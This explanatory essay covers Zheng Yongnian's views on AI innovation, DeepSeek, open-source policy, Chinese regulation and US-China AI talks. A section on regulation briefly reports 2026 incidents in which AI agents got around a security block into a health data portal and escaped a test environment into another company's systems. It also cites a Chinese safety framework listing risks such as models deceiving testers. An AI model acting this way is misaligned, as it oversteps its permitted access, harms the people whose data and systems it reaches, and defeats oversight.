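# Zheng Yongnian on AI governance and US–China technological rivalry

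## Who is Zheng Yongnian, and from what position does he speak about AI?

Zheng Yongnian (郑永年, born 1962) is a Chinese political scientist at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen), which is in mainland China. He studies Chinese politics, foreign policy and relations with the United States. Since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, he has also written and spoken often about artificial intelligence, mostly in Chinese. His degrees are in politics, not computing, and he approaches AI through subjects he had already studied for decades, such as US–China rivalry and how the Chinese state handles business and society. English-language newspapers call him an "adviser to Beijing", which may lead readers to take his remarks as hints of policy, but the label may overstate or misdescribe his influence.

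### Career and posts

Zheng studied at Peking University from 1981 to 1988 and stayed on as a lecturer for two years. He left for Princeton in 1990 and finished a doctorate in political science there in 1995. According to CUHK-Shenzhen's *Dean's Profile*, he joined the East Asian Institute, a research centre at the National University of Singapore, in 1997. He left in 2005 to become research director of the China Policy Institute at the University of Nottingham, and returned to the East Asian Institute as director in 2008. CUHK-Shenzhen says he held that job until 2020, but Zheng gives 2019 on his website. He moved to Shenzhen in 2020, aged 58, having spent his whole career outside mainland China apart from the two years of lecturing in Beijing.

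Zheng holds the X.Q. Deng Presidential Chair at CUHK-Shenzhen, where he is also dean of the School of Public Policy and runs the Institute for International Affairs in Qianhai, a business district of Shenzhen. In his *President's Message* for the institute, he describes its work as a mix of academic research, policy research and policy consultancy, and credits the support of "government at all levels".

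His other base is the Institute of Public Policy (IPP) at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou. IPP lists him on its Chinese staff page as an honorary professor and chairman of its academic committee, but describes him in English as its head. Most of the written record of his advice to officials comes through this institute.

### What he does for the government

Mo Daoming, a Guangzhou businessman, founded IPP with the university in 2012. In 2015 the Communist Party's Central Propaganda Department put it in the first, trial group of "national high-end think tanks", and in 2022 the foreign ministry named it a key partner for policy research. In 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China made it a prospective partner for work on public opinion. All this comes from *公共政策研究季刊* (2025), the IPP quarterly that Zheng edits. The link with the Cyberspace Administration is a little awkward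 because the agency must approve generative AI products before the public can use them, and Zheng thinks China over-regulates AI.

IPP's main product for officials is the internal policy report, which it sends to a ministry or party office. Officials there may "adopt" the report, and a leader may write an approving comment on it. IPP says it produces more than a hundred such reports a year and that nearly a third get attention at senior levels. It also says its executive director, Guo Hai, has had a hand in more than 110 reports since September 2019, with over 30 adopted or praised. These figures are IPP's own account of its success, and "adopted" could mean anything from a changed policy to a paragraph in someone's briefing.

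IPP's boldest claim is that the Greater Bay Area, Beijing's plan to integrate Guangdong, Hong Kong and Macau, grew out of its own proposal for a "Pan-Pearl River Delta" economic zone. Even if that is entirely true, it is regional planning, and the evidence of influence on technology policy is thinner. In spring 2025 IPP announced that ministries had adopted several of its papers, on subjects including the tariff war, the return of talent from abroad and the governance of science and technology. IPP did not give the papers' titles in the announcement, and it credited its researchers in general rather than Zheng.

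Zheng's clearest government appointment in his own name is in Hong Kong, where the city's government named him to the expert group of the Chief Executive's Policy Unit on 28 May 2025. He was appointed for one year, in the research strategy section, and there were 59 people on the list. That same month he became a special research fellow at Guangdong's centre for the study of Xi Jinping Thought, and he gave a keynote on AI and knowledge at a forum organised by the Propaganda Department. In March he had attended the China Development Forum as a representative of Chinese academia. Premier Li Qiang gave the opening speech there.

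In February 2025 the South China Morning Post called Zheng "a prominent adviser to Beijing", in a story that The Korea Times ran as *China is right to celebrate DeepSeek success but AI race isn't over*. By July 2026 he was a "top Beijing adviser" in the headline of a report by Orange Wang (2026), *Formal China-US G2 framework key to world peace*. The posts that both stories list for him are academic. The label is fair shorthand for a scholar whose institutes write for officials and produce papers that officials sometimes use. It does not establish that he holds a central government post, that the leadership has asked him about AI, or that any of his proposals is on its way to becoming policy.

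The July story is a reason not to read Zheng as a mouthpiece, because he was not repeating the foreign ministry's line. He was calling for an institutionalised "G2", a standing arrangement between China and the United States, after China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, had publicly argued against the idea.

### How his words travel

Zheng wrote columns for many years for Zaobao in Singapore and Xinbao in Hong Kong, according to *ZHENG Yongnian*, a 2017 conference biography from the Boao Forum. Much of his writing on AI still reads like a newspaper column, with a large claim, a historical parallel and few footnotes. These pieces now usually start as a talk in Chinese or an essay on an institute's social media account, typically on WeChat, a messaging app where Chinese organisations also publish articles. Other outlets then pick them up. His February 2025 remarks on DeepSeek, the Chinese AI company,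 began as a post on an account run by CUHK-Shenzhen. The South China Morning Post reported on the post in English, and the Korea Times reprinted part of that report.

On 22 September 2026, the day before Xi Jinping began a state visit to the United States, Shenzhen's news site carried an essay by Zheng (2026), *中美稳则天下稳* (roughly, "If China and the US are steady, the world is steady"). The editors added a note linking it to the visit and an AI-generated summary, although the essay warns of people growing stupid from relying on AI. Zheng writes that China and the United States are two superpowers, *not* a "group of two" in the manner of the G7. This seems inconsistent with July's headline about a formal G2. He may have moderated his wording over the two months, or the English shorthand may always have been looser than what he meant. Either way, an English quotation alone is weak support for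 an argument.

Interviews in official media call for a different kind of caution. In the same week as the Shenzhen essay, the Zhejiang Daily, the Party newspaper of Zheng's home province, published Zhu, He and Fang (2026), *要推动AI技术进步，也要探索人文方向* ("Advance AI technology, but explore a humanistic direction too"), an interview from a trade fair in Hangzhou. Zheng told the reporters that AI is a "technological Leviathan" that people will either tame or be tamed by. Much of the article is the reporters' paraphrase, and it ends with compliments to Hangzhou and a rhetorical flourish of their own, so it is hard to tell how much of the emphasis is Zheng's.

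*Social order in age of artificial intelligence* (Zheng, 2025) is a more reliable source. This article in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences sets out his fears about AI at length and has an English abstract. Even here, the English is milder than the Chinese. It uses "artificial ignorance" for 人工智残, a Chinese coinage closer to "artificial mental disability". The best source in English is probably a long interview he gave the South China Morning Post in September 2025, which Sinification, a newsletter on Chinese policy debates, republished as *Sinicising AI*. The "key points" listed above the interview are the newsletter editor's words, not Zheng's.

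Zheng has some room to criticise, and he uses it. In the Sinification interview he complained that some Chinese think tanks approve whatever the government proposes, while others call everything it does wrong, and that neither kind is really a think tank. A 2025 article in IPP's quarterly, whose four writers thank Zheng for his close guidance, proposes loosening the "firewall" that China uses to block foreign websites. This criticism is not timid, but it comes as advice on how China can do better, and he tends to avoid questions about ideology. Asked whether a Chinese "knowledge system" would look like a bid for global narrative power, he replied that ideology "is not something scholars can control". If Zheng does not complain about something, that is therefore only weak evidence that he approves of it.

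### The theory he brought to AI

Zheng set out a theory of technology and politics long before chatbots appeared, in *Technological Empowerment* (2008), a book about the internet in China. He argued that the internet strengthens the state and society at once. In his account, officials can administer faster and see more clearly what people are angry about, while citizens can get information easily, find one another and press the government. Each side then changes in response to the other. Many Western observers at the time expected the internet to gradually weaken one-party rule, and others feared that it would give the Party a perfect instrument of control. Zheng thought both groups wrongly treated power as a fixed sum that one side wins from the other. In 2025 he again said that the internet empowers both the government and the various groups in society.

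One of the book's cases is the death of Sun Zhigang, a young graphic designer. In March 2003 police in Guangzhou detained him for not carrying a residence permit, and he died in custody after a beating. A local newspaper broke the story, and anger spread online. By June the central government had abolished the system of detaining migrants without papers. The online protesters won a change in the law, which also let the leadership get rid of a discredited rule and look responsive.

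Other online campaigns failed, and Zheng explained the difference using two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman. "Voice" is criticism meant to get the state to correct itself, and reform-minded officials can support it. The state represses "exit", which challenges its authority altogether. Zheng's own public complaints about policy are all voice in this sense.

Zheng has revised his 2008 view and now writes that the idea of general empowerment needs correcting, because AI distributes its power so unevenly.

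In a later book, *Market in State* (2018), Zheng and Huang Yanjie argue that China's market sits inside the state, so the Western picture of a state setting rules for a separate market does not fit. In their account, small traders and local firms at the bottom compete quite freely, large private firms in the middle do well as long as they stay on good terms with the government, and state-owned companies hold the top. The state lets markets grow where they are useful and keeps the power to step in. Zheng expressed a similar view in 2025, when he described Chinese state and society as a continuum with no clear boundary and added that market and state are "not strictly separate either". AI companies would belong to the middle layer, so when Zheng asks the government to relax its grip on them, he is asking the state to show restraint while remaining dominant.

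### Open models, chip controls and decoupling

Three terms run through everything he says about the rivalry.

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Some companies keep their weights secret and sell access over the internet, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. An **open-source model** is one whose developer publishes the weights, and often technical papers too, so that others can run the model on their own machines and change it. If the developer publishes the weights but not the training data and code, the stricter term is "open-weight". Researchers at IPP use that term for both V3 and R1, the models that Hangzhou-based DeepSeek released in December 2024 and January 2025. Openness matters between rivals in large part because nobody can recall weights once they are published, so a company that cannot buy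 a foreign product may still be able to download one.

**Chip export controls** are US rules that, since October 2022, have restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Training a leading model takes many thousands of such chips, and the best designs are American. The rules also cover foreign companies whose products depend on American technology, so the United States needs other countries to cooperate, and their companies push back. The same IPP researchers repeat a story from unnamed insiders that the Chinese memory-chip maker CXMT escaped one round of restrictions partly because Tokyo Electron, a big Japanese supplier, had lobbied the White House through its partners in Washington. The story is hearsay, but it illustrates the institute's view that outsiders cannot fully isolate China unless China also closes itself off.

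**Decoupling** means deliberately cutting trade, investment and technology ties between the US and China, for example through chip controls and tariffs. According to a timeline in IPP's quarterly, American tariffs on Chinese goods reached 145% in April 2025 and Chinese tariffs on American goods reached 125%, high enough to make much trade unprofitable. Within days Washington had exempted smartphones, laptops and chip-making equipment from its newest tariffs, and on 12 May the two governments agreed to lower the rates. Zheng holds that the two economies can hardly decouple completely, even in high technology, and points out that direct trade between them still came to about $550 billion in 2025. But he also says that the great majority of that trade is outside high technology, so the figure is poor evidence for the part of his claim that concerns AI.

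## Why does he think America led in AI, and what did DeepSeek change?

Zheng thinks America led in AI because its universities, companies and investors work together better than China's do. In his view, DeepSeek showed that a Chinese company could get close to the leaders in AI by building on work that others had published. Within weeks, he was warning readers not to believe that DeepSeek had put China ahead.

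### Three conditions for innovation

A 2023 essay by Zheng on ChatGPT itself is hard to find. The closest is his long article on the "middle-technology trap", published in November 2023 in the Bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The abridged version in IPP's quarterly never mentions ChatGPT, so it only implies why the chatbot was developed in America. Zheng used the same framework to discuss DeepSeek in 2025, and much of what he says about AI and industry relies on it.

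A poor country can grow quickly by copying technology that richer countries have perfected. Once it has copied what is available, it must invent new technology or keep improving what it has, and a country that manages neither is in the trap. Zheng puts China between 4 and 7 on a scale of 1 to 10 for applied technology. He also thinks it has too few "zero to one" inventions, which create entirely new technologies.

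To escape, he argues, a country needs universities and institutes that do basic research, companies that turn research into products, and a financial system that funds both. Curiosity drives basic research, so the state should give scientists a decent salary, freedom and contact with foreign colleagues. Turning research into products costs far more and often fails. Governments struggle to justify such bets and ordinary banks avoid them, so the money has to come from venture capitalists, who buy shares in many young companies and expect a few successes to pay for the failures. If any of the three is missing, innovation stops partway.

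Zheng finds all of them in America, and he gives the American state a larger role than it has in the usual free-market account. In a 2024 article, Zheng and He Dongni, a researcher in Guangzhou, point to the Bayh-Dole Act of 1980, which let contractors keep patents on federally funded inventions. They also credit immigration laws that favoured skilled workers, and government departments that funded and bought new technology. By their figures, immigrants held about 65% of computing and mathematical jobs in Silicon Valley before the 2008 financial crisis, and the San Francisco Bay Area attracts nearly half of American venture capital.

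Zheng wrote in 2023 that China's biggest gap is venture capital. State-owned banks dominate the system and lend mainly to state-owned companies, so money goes to firms that do not need it while start-ups go without. Chinese venture funds try to recover their money too soon. He also complained that public research money goes to applied projects, that bureaucratic reviews push scientists towards "useful" work, and that state laboratories are closed to each other and to private firms.

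Investment figures support his point about money. In *DeepSeek引发的AI发展路径思考* (roughly, "Thoughts on AI's path of development, prompted by DeepSeek"), Li Guojie (2025), a computer scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, puts American investment in AI in 2023 at $67.2 billion, 8.7 times China's. In generative AI, the kind behind chatbots, private investors put in about $22.5 billion in America and $650 million in China. The diagnosis was common at the time. In *China's ChatGPT quandary the result of a lack of vision*, Jiang reported in 2023 that a researcher at the same academy blamed a lack of visionary leaders and funding.

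The framework fits ChatGPT's funding well, but it fits the research behind it less well. OpenAI could afford to scale up the transformer, the design ChatGPT depends on, largely because Microsoft invested billions. But Google's researchers published that design, whereas Zheng's 2023 article left basic research mostly to universities. In November 2025 he wrote in the Economic Daily that large companies increasingly do basic research too and can pass the results straight to their own engineers, which is closer to what happened. The framework can explain why ChatGPT was more likely to come from America than from China, but it is too general to explain why OpenAI released such a chatbot before Google did.

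In a 2024 interview, Zheng still considered America ahead in large models and algorithms, and China ahead in regulation and applications of big data.

### The "victory of open source"

DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, just before the Chinese New Year holiday. On 7 February, the Global Times website carried an interview with Zheng by Xiakedao, a commentary account run by the overseas edition of People's Daily. Zheng said he, like everyone else, had tried DeepSeek over the holiday, and he called the excitement a "victory of open source".

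Zheng first argued that before DeepSeek, American companies had a monopoly on leading models and could charge what they liked, which inflated chip prices and investors' valuations of the models. DeepSeek showed that a large model might not need so much money or so many chips, so prices came down. He compared this to having only one bank, which can set any terms it likes until a second one opens. He called the idea that only vast capital can produce such technology a myth made up by the owners of capital.

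He argued that openness works because every technology contains small mistakes, and a crowd will find more of them than one genius will. DeepSeek had built on open work and then published its own papers, so developers anywhere could check the results and improve on them. He did not expect American scientists to be very shocked, since they assume that someone will always overtake an open technology. But he thought some American politicians would be frightened, because they had believed that nearly all the cutting-edge competition was between American companies.

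Zheng called DeepSeek a "milestone-style improvement" that went in the same direction as the American models by another route. He refused to call it a wholly new path. If it had been entirely new, he said, others would have found it hard to copy, and DeepSeek might have closed itself off and become the next monopoly.

Li's account of the engineering supports him. V3 has 671 billion parameters (another word for weights), but it divides most of them among specialised "experts" and uses only about 37 billion at a time, which saves a lot of computing. DeepSeek also cut the memory the model needs while running to 5–13% of what other large models use. According to Li, DeepSeek didn't originate any of these ideas but pushed other people's published work to its limit. Pajot, in *A "DeepSeek Moment"?*, a memo for the French Institute of International Relations, likewise sees DeepSeek's work as more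 an optimisation than a revolution.

Zheng's point about costs is shakier, and Pajot notes doubts about the company's figures. The best-known figure, about $5.6 million, comes from DeepSeek's technical report and covers only the final training run of V3. It leaves out earlier research and experiments, so comparing it with an American company's whole budget makes little sense. Nvidia, the American chipmaker, lost $589 billion in market value in one day, but that reflects investors' fears that day rather than the worth of its chips. Li still sees a need for computing power, and expects that running models for users will come to require more of it than training them.

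A developer can benefit from someone else's spending by training a model on the answers of a stronger one, a technique called distillation. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had seen signs that DeepSeek had done this with OpenAI's models. If so, DeepSeek's low costs depended partly on expensive closed models, which would undermine the claim that open models beat closed ones, though the engineering savings would still be real. Distillation is common. Li describes, with approval, a Stanford team that distilled one of Google's models into a version of Alibaba's Qwen in 26 minutes, for less than $50 of computing.

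Zheng overstated one piece of evidence when he said that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had admitted that closing the company's models was a strategic mistake. Altman had written that OpenAI was "on the wrong side of history" on open source, but added that not everyone at the company agreed and that changing its approach was not its highest priority.

### What DeepSeek had not changed

Later in February, Zheng posted a much less enthusiastic essay. According to a report reprinted by The Korea Times, he calls DeepSeek a milestone but says America still leads overall, and warns that the wave of nationalist pride could hurt China in the harder competition ahead.

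The obvious problem was that China still could not make the most advanced chips, which matter to everything from manufacturing to defence. Zheng thought data quality was equally important. American companies draw on data from all over the world, he wrote, while China's large stock is "isolated". This is partly because of the "limited openness of the internet" and partly because companies, government departments and regions inside China find it difficult to combine their data. Developers may therefore be unable to get hospital records or factory measurements that would be useful for training a model.

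The barriers inside China are probably the stronger part of this argument, because Chinese developers already train on foreign text and DeepSeek's models work well in English. A closed internet does more damage indirectly, for example by cutting Chinese products off from foreign users and their feedback.

By April Zheng sounded even more doubtful. In his article on social order, he wrote that meaningful competition in AI was among a few big American companies, not between America and China, and that American firms were talking up the Chinese threat. He thought the gap remained huge, from technology and data to models and applications. DeepSeek had broken a near-monopoly, but it had done so through open source, and nobody could say when others would overtake it.

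This is very close to the belief that he had attributed to American politicians in February, when he said that DeepSeek had proved it wrong. He may have been more upbeat for a state-media interview at the height of the excitement than for an academic journal. It is also possible to hold both views, if one good model shows that China can compete but not that it can keep up. He does not reconcile them, though, and anyone who quotes only the February interview will make him sound more confident about China than he was. (He has a separate complaint, in the interview that Sinification republished, that DeepSeek produces knowledge in the same way as ChatGPT.)

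### Open source as national policy

In the cooler February essay, Zheng proposed that China make open source a national policy for AI models. He complained that many Chinese companies had started from Western open source and then closed their own products, which he said slows their progress and will eventually leave them behind. The idea goes back to his 2023 article, where he compared the world's science to a mountain that all civilisations have built. He wrote that America wants to push China off the mountain, and that China would be foolish to walk away and try to build another.

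A "national policy" could mean anything from ordering companies to publish their models to subsidizing those that do. In their 2024 article, Zheng and He Dongni say more specifically that the results of government-funded research should be opened first, for any company to use. Opening private models is harder, because a company that publishes its weights gives its rivals something it paid to make. Alibaba has released many Qwen models openly, but when it launched Qwen2.5-Max, nine days after R1, it kept the weights and sold access. Zheng argues that technology improves faster when it is open, which is good for the industry but not necessarily for the company that pays to develop it.

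By August 2026 he was treating openness as a difference between the two countries. According to a summary on Huxiu, a Chinese business site, his speech to IPP's annual conference described American AI as closed, expensive and suited to rich economies, and Chinese AI as open, cheap and better suited to developing countries. This oversimplifies the difference, since Meta has published the weights of large models since 2023 and OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025.

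Zheng also wants changes in finance. He told Xiakedao that China should curb speculation but support real venture investment. Otherwise, he said, some of its "new productive forces", the leadership's term for growth driven by advanced technology, would never develop. In 2023 he had suggested that state investment funds act as venture investors and that China set up small state banks to serve small companies. He conceded that the bodies managing state capital would first have to learn to think long term.

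DeepSeek does not fit this part of Zheng's programme well. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through his hedge fund, High-Flyer, so it came close to the leading AI companies without the venture capital system that Zheng considers essential. This suggests that other kinds of long-term funding can sometimes serve the same purpose, though one company with a rich backer does not refute a claim about a whole economy.

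In the November 2025 article he also proposed special innovation zones in cities such as Beijing, Shanghai, Shenzhen and Hangzhou. He argued that reforms that go through ministries tend to fragment because each ministry controls only a piece. He would give one place authority over the whole package, then extend what works to other places. In the same article he criticised local governments for all rushing into AI, computing power and electric cars at once, a problem that zones in half a dozen cities could easily make worse.

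### Hangzhou, Shenzhen and the places between

Zheng thinks AI develops in a few regions more than across whole countries. In America, he names a strip from Silicon Valley to Texas and another from Boston to New York. In the February interview, he named the Yangtze delta and the Greater Bay Area as China's regions, and said Beijing does excellent basic research but often has to go to those two regions to apply it. In April, he counted Beijing as a third centre.

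Hangzhou, in the Yangtze delta, is Zheng's model of how the ingredients for innovation combine. It is home to the "six little dragons", a group of start-ups that includes DeepSeek and the robot maker Unitree. He calls the city a "regionally embedded" (地域嵌入型) ecosystem, meaning that new companies can find talent, money and the other ingredients already rooted there. The government builds the infrastructure, as in the districts of Yuhang and Binjiang, on a scale that he thinks private companies could not manage. Silicon Valley, by contrast, has the world's best internet industry but poor infrastructure. Zhejiang University plays something like the role of Stanford. The surrounding province also has a large middle class, and Zheng believes that only a middle-class society makes risky, long-term investments in innovation.

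Because the dragons' founders and staff are so young, Zheng concludes that the government should steer investment towards young people. Li says that DeepSeek, for example, turned away anyone with more than eight years' experience and consisted almost entirely of new graduates and doctoral interns from top Chinese universities. These people had stayed in China, which tempers Zheng's worry that over-regulation is driving talent abroad.

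This account describes Hangzhou convincingly but is weaker at explaining its success, because he offered it after the city had succeeded, and other rich Chinese cities have good universities and new business districts but have not produced a company like DeepSeek. He still held this view in September 2026, when he told Zhu and colleagues that Hangzhou's technical base and its links between research and industry were very good.

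He is more critical of the Greater Bay Area, where he works. His 2024 article with He Dongni describes the region as excellent at manufacturing but weak at discovery. In 2022, companies accounted for 87.1% of Guangdong's research and development spending, and universities for 5.4%. Of the 254 national key laboratories in academic disciplines, Guangdong had 11 and Beijing had 79. The region had 70 "unicorns", private start-ups worth more than a billion dollars, compared with 190 in San Francisco.

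The two writers say that Hong Kong's financial power has not yet turned into support for innovation, though it should make finance the region's strength. Since the pandemic, venture funds have found fewer sources of money, and they often need their money back before a project is ready. The region's cities also compete to attract the same industries.

They propose a "super Temasek", named after Singapore's state investment company. The nine mainland cities would contribute from their government investment funds, Hong Kong and Macau would add public money, and professional managers would invest it across the region according to what each city does best. The mainland cities' funds already exceeded 840 billion yuan in 2022, so the proposal is more about coordination than new money. Pooling the money would probably reduce duplication, but venture capital works partly because many investors make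 different bets. If one giant fund misjudged a technology, the whole region would suffer.

### Huang Ping's different remedy

Huang Ping, a younger colleague of Zheng's at CUHK-Shenzhen and the Qianhai institute, shares much of Zheng's diagnosis but recommends a different response. His September 2025 essay, published in English in Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question*, cites Zheng's view that China is still at a medium level of technology. Huang says China is weak at going from "0 to 1" but strong at going from "1 to 10", which means improving a technology, making it cheap and selling it widely.

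He sees a smaller gap in AI than Zheng did that April. He says the two countries are now in the same generation, with America clearly ahead in general-purpose models and chips, and China strong in industrial uses. He calls this a stalemate and thinks that "not losing" would amount to winning for China.

Zheng and Huang disagree most about basic research. Zheng blames China's weakness on institutions, which can change, while Huang blames it on culture, following the philosopher Wu Guosheng, who argues that Chinese tradition values useful learning over knowledge for its own sake. Both say that money meant for basic research ends up in applied work. Zheng concludes that China must define basic research properly and protect it. Huang thinks applied projects get the money by being labelled basic research, so he wants China to stop spending so heavily under that name. He would rather have the state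 act as a customer, with hospitals, schools and state-owned companies buying AI products, even immature ones, so that firms can improve them in use.

Culture is a doubtful explanation for something changing so fast. Li cites a count of papers at three leading machine-learning conferences from 2020 to 2024, with 8,491 Chinese authors and 14,766 American ones. The Chinese number had risen roughly eightfold. He also rejects the term "0 to 1" for AI, because he thinks machines improve gradually and sees no line between those that are intelligent and those that are not.

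Huang's plan is cheaper than Zheng's and would show results sooner, but it relies on others continuing to make and publish breakthroughs. DeepSeek relied on that too. Zheng wants China to spend on basic research so that it depends less on other people's breakthroughs.

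## How does he think China should regulate AI and deal with the United States?

Zheng wants China to loosen its AI rules, though not as far as the United States has, and he wants the two countries to talk about AI and keep trading. He doubts that America can shut China out. Since 2024 the two governments have resumed talks, as he wanted, but his doubts about the chip controls now look less justified.

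### Engine and brakes

In the spring of 2024, shortly after American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva, IPP interviewed Zheng about where such talks might lead. Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, translated the interview into English.

Zheng compared technological development to a car, which needs both an engine and brakes. He thought America had the engine and China had the brakes. American companies kept producing new systems, partly because almost no federal rules slowed them down. He also called American AI a "spear" and Chinese AI a "shield", and thought the two could complement each other.

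Zheng therefore thought each country could learn from the other. America could learn from China's rules, he said, citing the fake phone calls in Joe Biden's voice that urged people not to vote in a primary election. He called China "regulation-oriented" and said it needed to learn how Americans promote development. In his view, China had done well at regulation and should now work on development.

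*Seeking common ground for meaningful Sino-US dialogue* (2024), published in the state-run China Daily, kept Zheng's advice to the United States but cut his advice to China, which makes him look like simply a defender of Chinese regulation.

### Over-regulation

In 2025 Zheng mainly emphasized developing AI. According to The Korea Times, he wrote in his February essay on DeepSeek that China should "moderately relax regulation" without completely deregulating as America had. He blamed over-regulation for the loss of AI talent to other countries, especially the United States.

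That September, in the interview that Sinification republished, he placed China between America and the European Union. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by the risk they pose to society and imposes stricter rules on riskier uses. Zheng thinks this has stifled innovation. He also thinks Europe is stuck, because some of its leaders want looser rules for their own companies and tighter ones for American companies, while the EU is committed to consistent rules.

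Zheng mainly argues that China should make it easier for companies to apply new technologies at home. Otherwise, he says, companies will take those technologies elsewhere, and to America if only America deregulates. Chinese companies with no new markets to enter will also keep fighting over the old ones, a self-defeating competition that Chinese speakers call "involution". He would keep proper rules on labour rights and the environment but relax those that stop technologies from reaching the market. He did not name any rule he would repeal. He is not arguing for a smaller state in general, since he also wants national AI legislation and state control of large platforms.

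The obvious candidate for repeal is the review of AI products before release. Since August 2023, a company that offers the Chinese public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion has had to assess its security and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies should test for problems, many of them political, using a bank of at least 2,000 questions, and check that at least 90% of a sample of the answers are acceptable.

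But the measures exempt research and tools that a company does not offer to the public. A factory can use a model to inspect parts without going through this review. So the rules probably restrict consumer chatbots more than the industrial uses that Zheng most wants.

China has also held back from the kind of general law that Zheng Yongnian criticises in Europe. According to The Korea Times, a draft AI law went to the national legislature's standing committee in 2024, but the authorities shelved it because companies and scholars disagreed so much. In September 2026 China still seemed to be relying on separate rules. Zheng Youde (2026), a law professor in Wuhan, discusses these rules in *防范AI“失控”,中美如何合作* (roughly, "How China and the US can cooperate to keep AI under control") and lists model filing, testing, technical standards and labels on AI-generated content as the areas where China has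 gained experience.

He also describes a new government framework, the third version of China's guidance on AI safety. It calls for grading risks by where a system operates, how capable it is and how widely people use it, and for tolerating failure in low-risk experiments. This is close to what Zheng Yongnian recommends. The framework also adds restraints of another kind by listing risks such as models that acquire resources without permission, deceive their testers or break out of isolation.

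### Manus

Zheng cites Manus, a start-up with roots in Wuhan, as an example of the damage. It makes an AI agent, software that carries out multi-step tasks such as researching a subject and writing it up. Manus launched the agent in March 2025 and moved its headquarters to Singapore within months. Zheng said the move reflected over-regulation in China.

Chinese rules probably played some part in Manus's departure. Its agent ran largely on Anthropic's Claude, an American model, and Chinese regulators had not approved foreign models for public use. A version for China would have needed a Chinese model and a regulatory review. Manus had planned such a version with Alibaba's Qwen team before it left.

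But American rules also pushed Manus toward Singapore. Benchmark, a Californian venture capital firm, led a $75 million investment in the company that spring, and the US Treasury asked whether the deal fell under new limits on investing in Chinese AI. Anthropic did not offer Claude in China. A company in Singapore could get American money, models and customers more easily, and this would have been true even if China had no AI rules. Manus is therefore better evidence of how the US–China rivalry affects start-ups than of over-regulation.

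In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, and in January China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on technology exports and overseas investment. The ministry was checking whether Manus had been allowed to leave, while Zheng had wanted China to give such companies better reasons to stay.

### The case for stronger brakes

Events in 2026 make it harder to argue for less regulation in general. In June an OpenAI agent gathering medical data in Australia got around a security block and into a government health institute's data portal. OpenAI noticed in August and told the Australians on 10 September, according to China Central Television's *中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) ("A turning point for China and the US on AI?"). In July other OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models.

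Reviewing a chatbot's answers would not have prevented either incident. China could relax that review and still require much stricter tests of agents that act on their own. Because a car has one set of brakes, Zheng's comparison makes regulation seem like a single choice about how hard to press, but it is more useful to ask what each rule does.

The argument from competition has a second problem. In 2024 Zheng observed that American technology companies were citing competition from China to lobby against regulation. A year later he made the same argument about America when he urged China to relax its rules. If both governments accept this reasoning, each will loosen its rules because the other has, and neither will have the brakes he says every country needs.

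Caution also harms people, such as patients who need a medical tool that has been delayed. Zheng Youde cites Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, who argues that policymakers pay too much attention to the harm AI might do and too little to what people lose when they don't use it. This argument supports looser rules for ordinary applications, but it does little to excuse a company that cannot keep an AI agent out of someone else's computers.

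America is no longer quite the car without brakes that Zheng described. On 29 September 2026 Donald Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal risk monitoring, dedicated safety teams, outside review and independent board-level oversight. The Guardian pointed out that nothing in the accord is legally binding, and China Central Television repeated the comment. Zheng's contrast between the two countries therefore still holds for law, but less well for what companies have agreed to do.

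His comparison has since come into common use. Zaobao's *既要防失控又不愿落后* (2026; roughly, "Guarding against loss of control without falling behind") describes some American technology leaders as afraid that the car is going too fast, and China as fitting brakes so that it can drive faster and more steadily.

### A new nuclear negotiation?

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, thought AI was the one subject that could bring the United States and China into serious negotiations. As Zheng retells the argument, America and the Soviet Union each had enough nuclear weapons to destroy the other, and that shared danger forced them to talk. Climate change, public health and the spread of nuclear weapons no longer push Washington and Beijing to do the same, but AI might, because it threatens both countries and everyone else.

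Zheng agrees that AI is dangerous and says it could change the world order more than nuclear weapons did. But he hopes US–China talks on AI will not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation". The Soviet–American talks produced only a wary "cold peace". Nuclear weapons serve mostly as a deterrent, whereas people use AI every day, so he thinks turning AI into purely a tool of strategic competition would be a disaster for both countries. AI also spreads easily, and he believes neither country can completely keep out the other's AI.

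These are good reasons to expect arms-control treaties to work badly for AI. Inspectors cannot count the copies of a model whose weights are on the internet the way they can count missiles. But these reasons do less to justify ignoring the Cold War altogether, because some of its most useful agreements required very little trust. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, for example, Moscow and Washington set up a direct line so that their leaders could reach each other before a mistake led to war.

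The two governments have now agreed on something similar for AI. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that they held no official AI dialogue for more than two years after the Geneva meeting of May 2024. Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again. In September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could affect national security, according to Sedensky's Associated Press report *Bessent* (2026). Days later the two countries agreed to set up a channel for such incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026).

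Xiao says a channel might matter because if an AI system gives a false warning or launches a cyberattack that nobody ordered, the other government may take it for a deliberate attack and have very little time to find out otherwise. China Central Television repeats a CNN story that shows how this could start. American forces were preparing to board a merchant ship because of a report that it was carrying nuclear material. An officer then checked and found that an analyst's chatbot had misidentified the cargo.

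So far the two governments have done little more than promise the channel. Kevin Rudd, the former Australian prime minister, told the Chinese broadcaster that he understood it was already running. But six weeks later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

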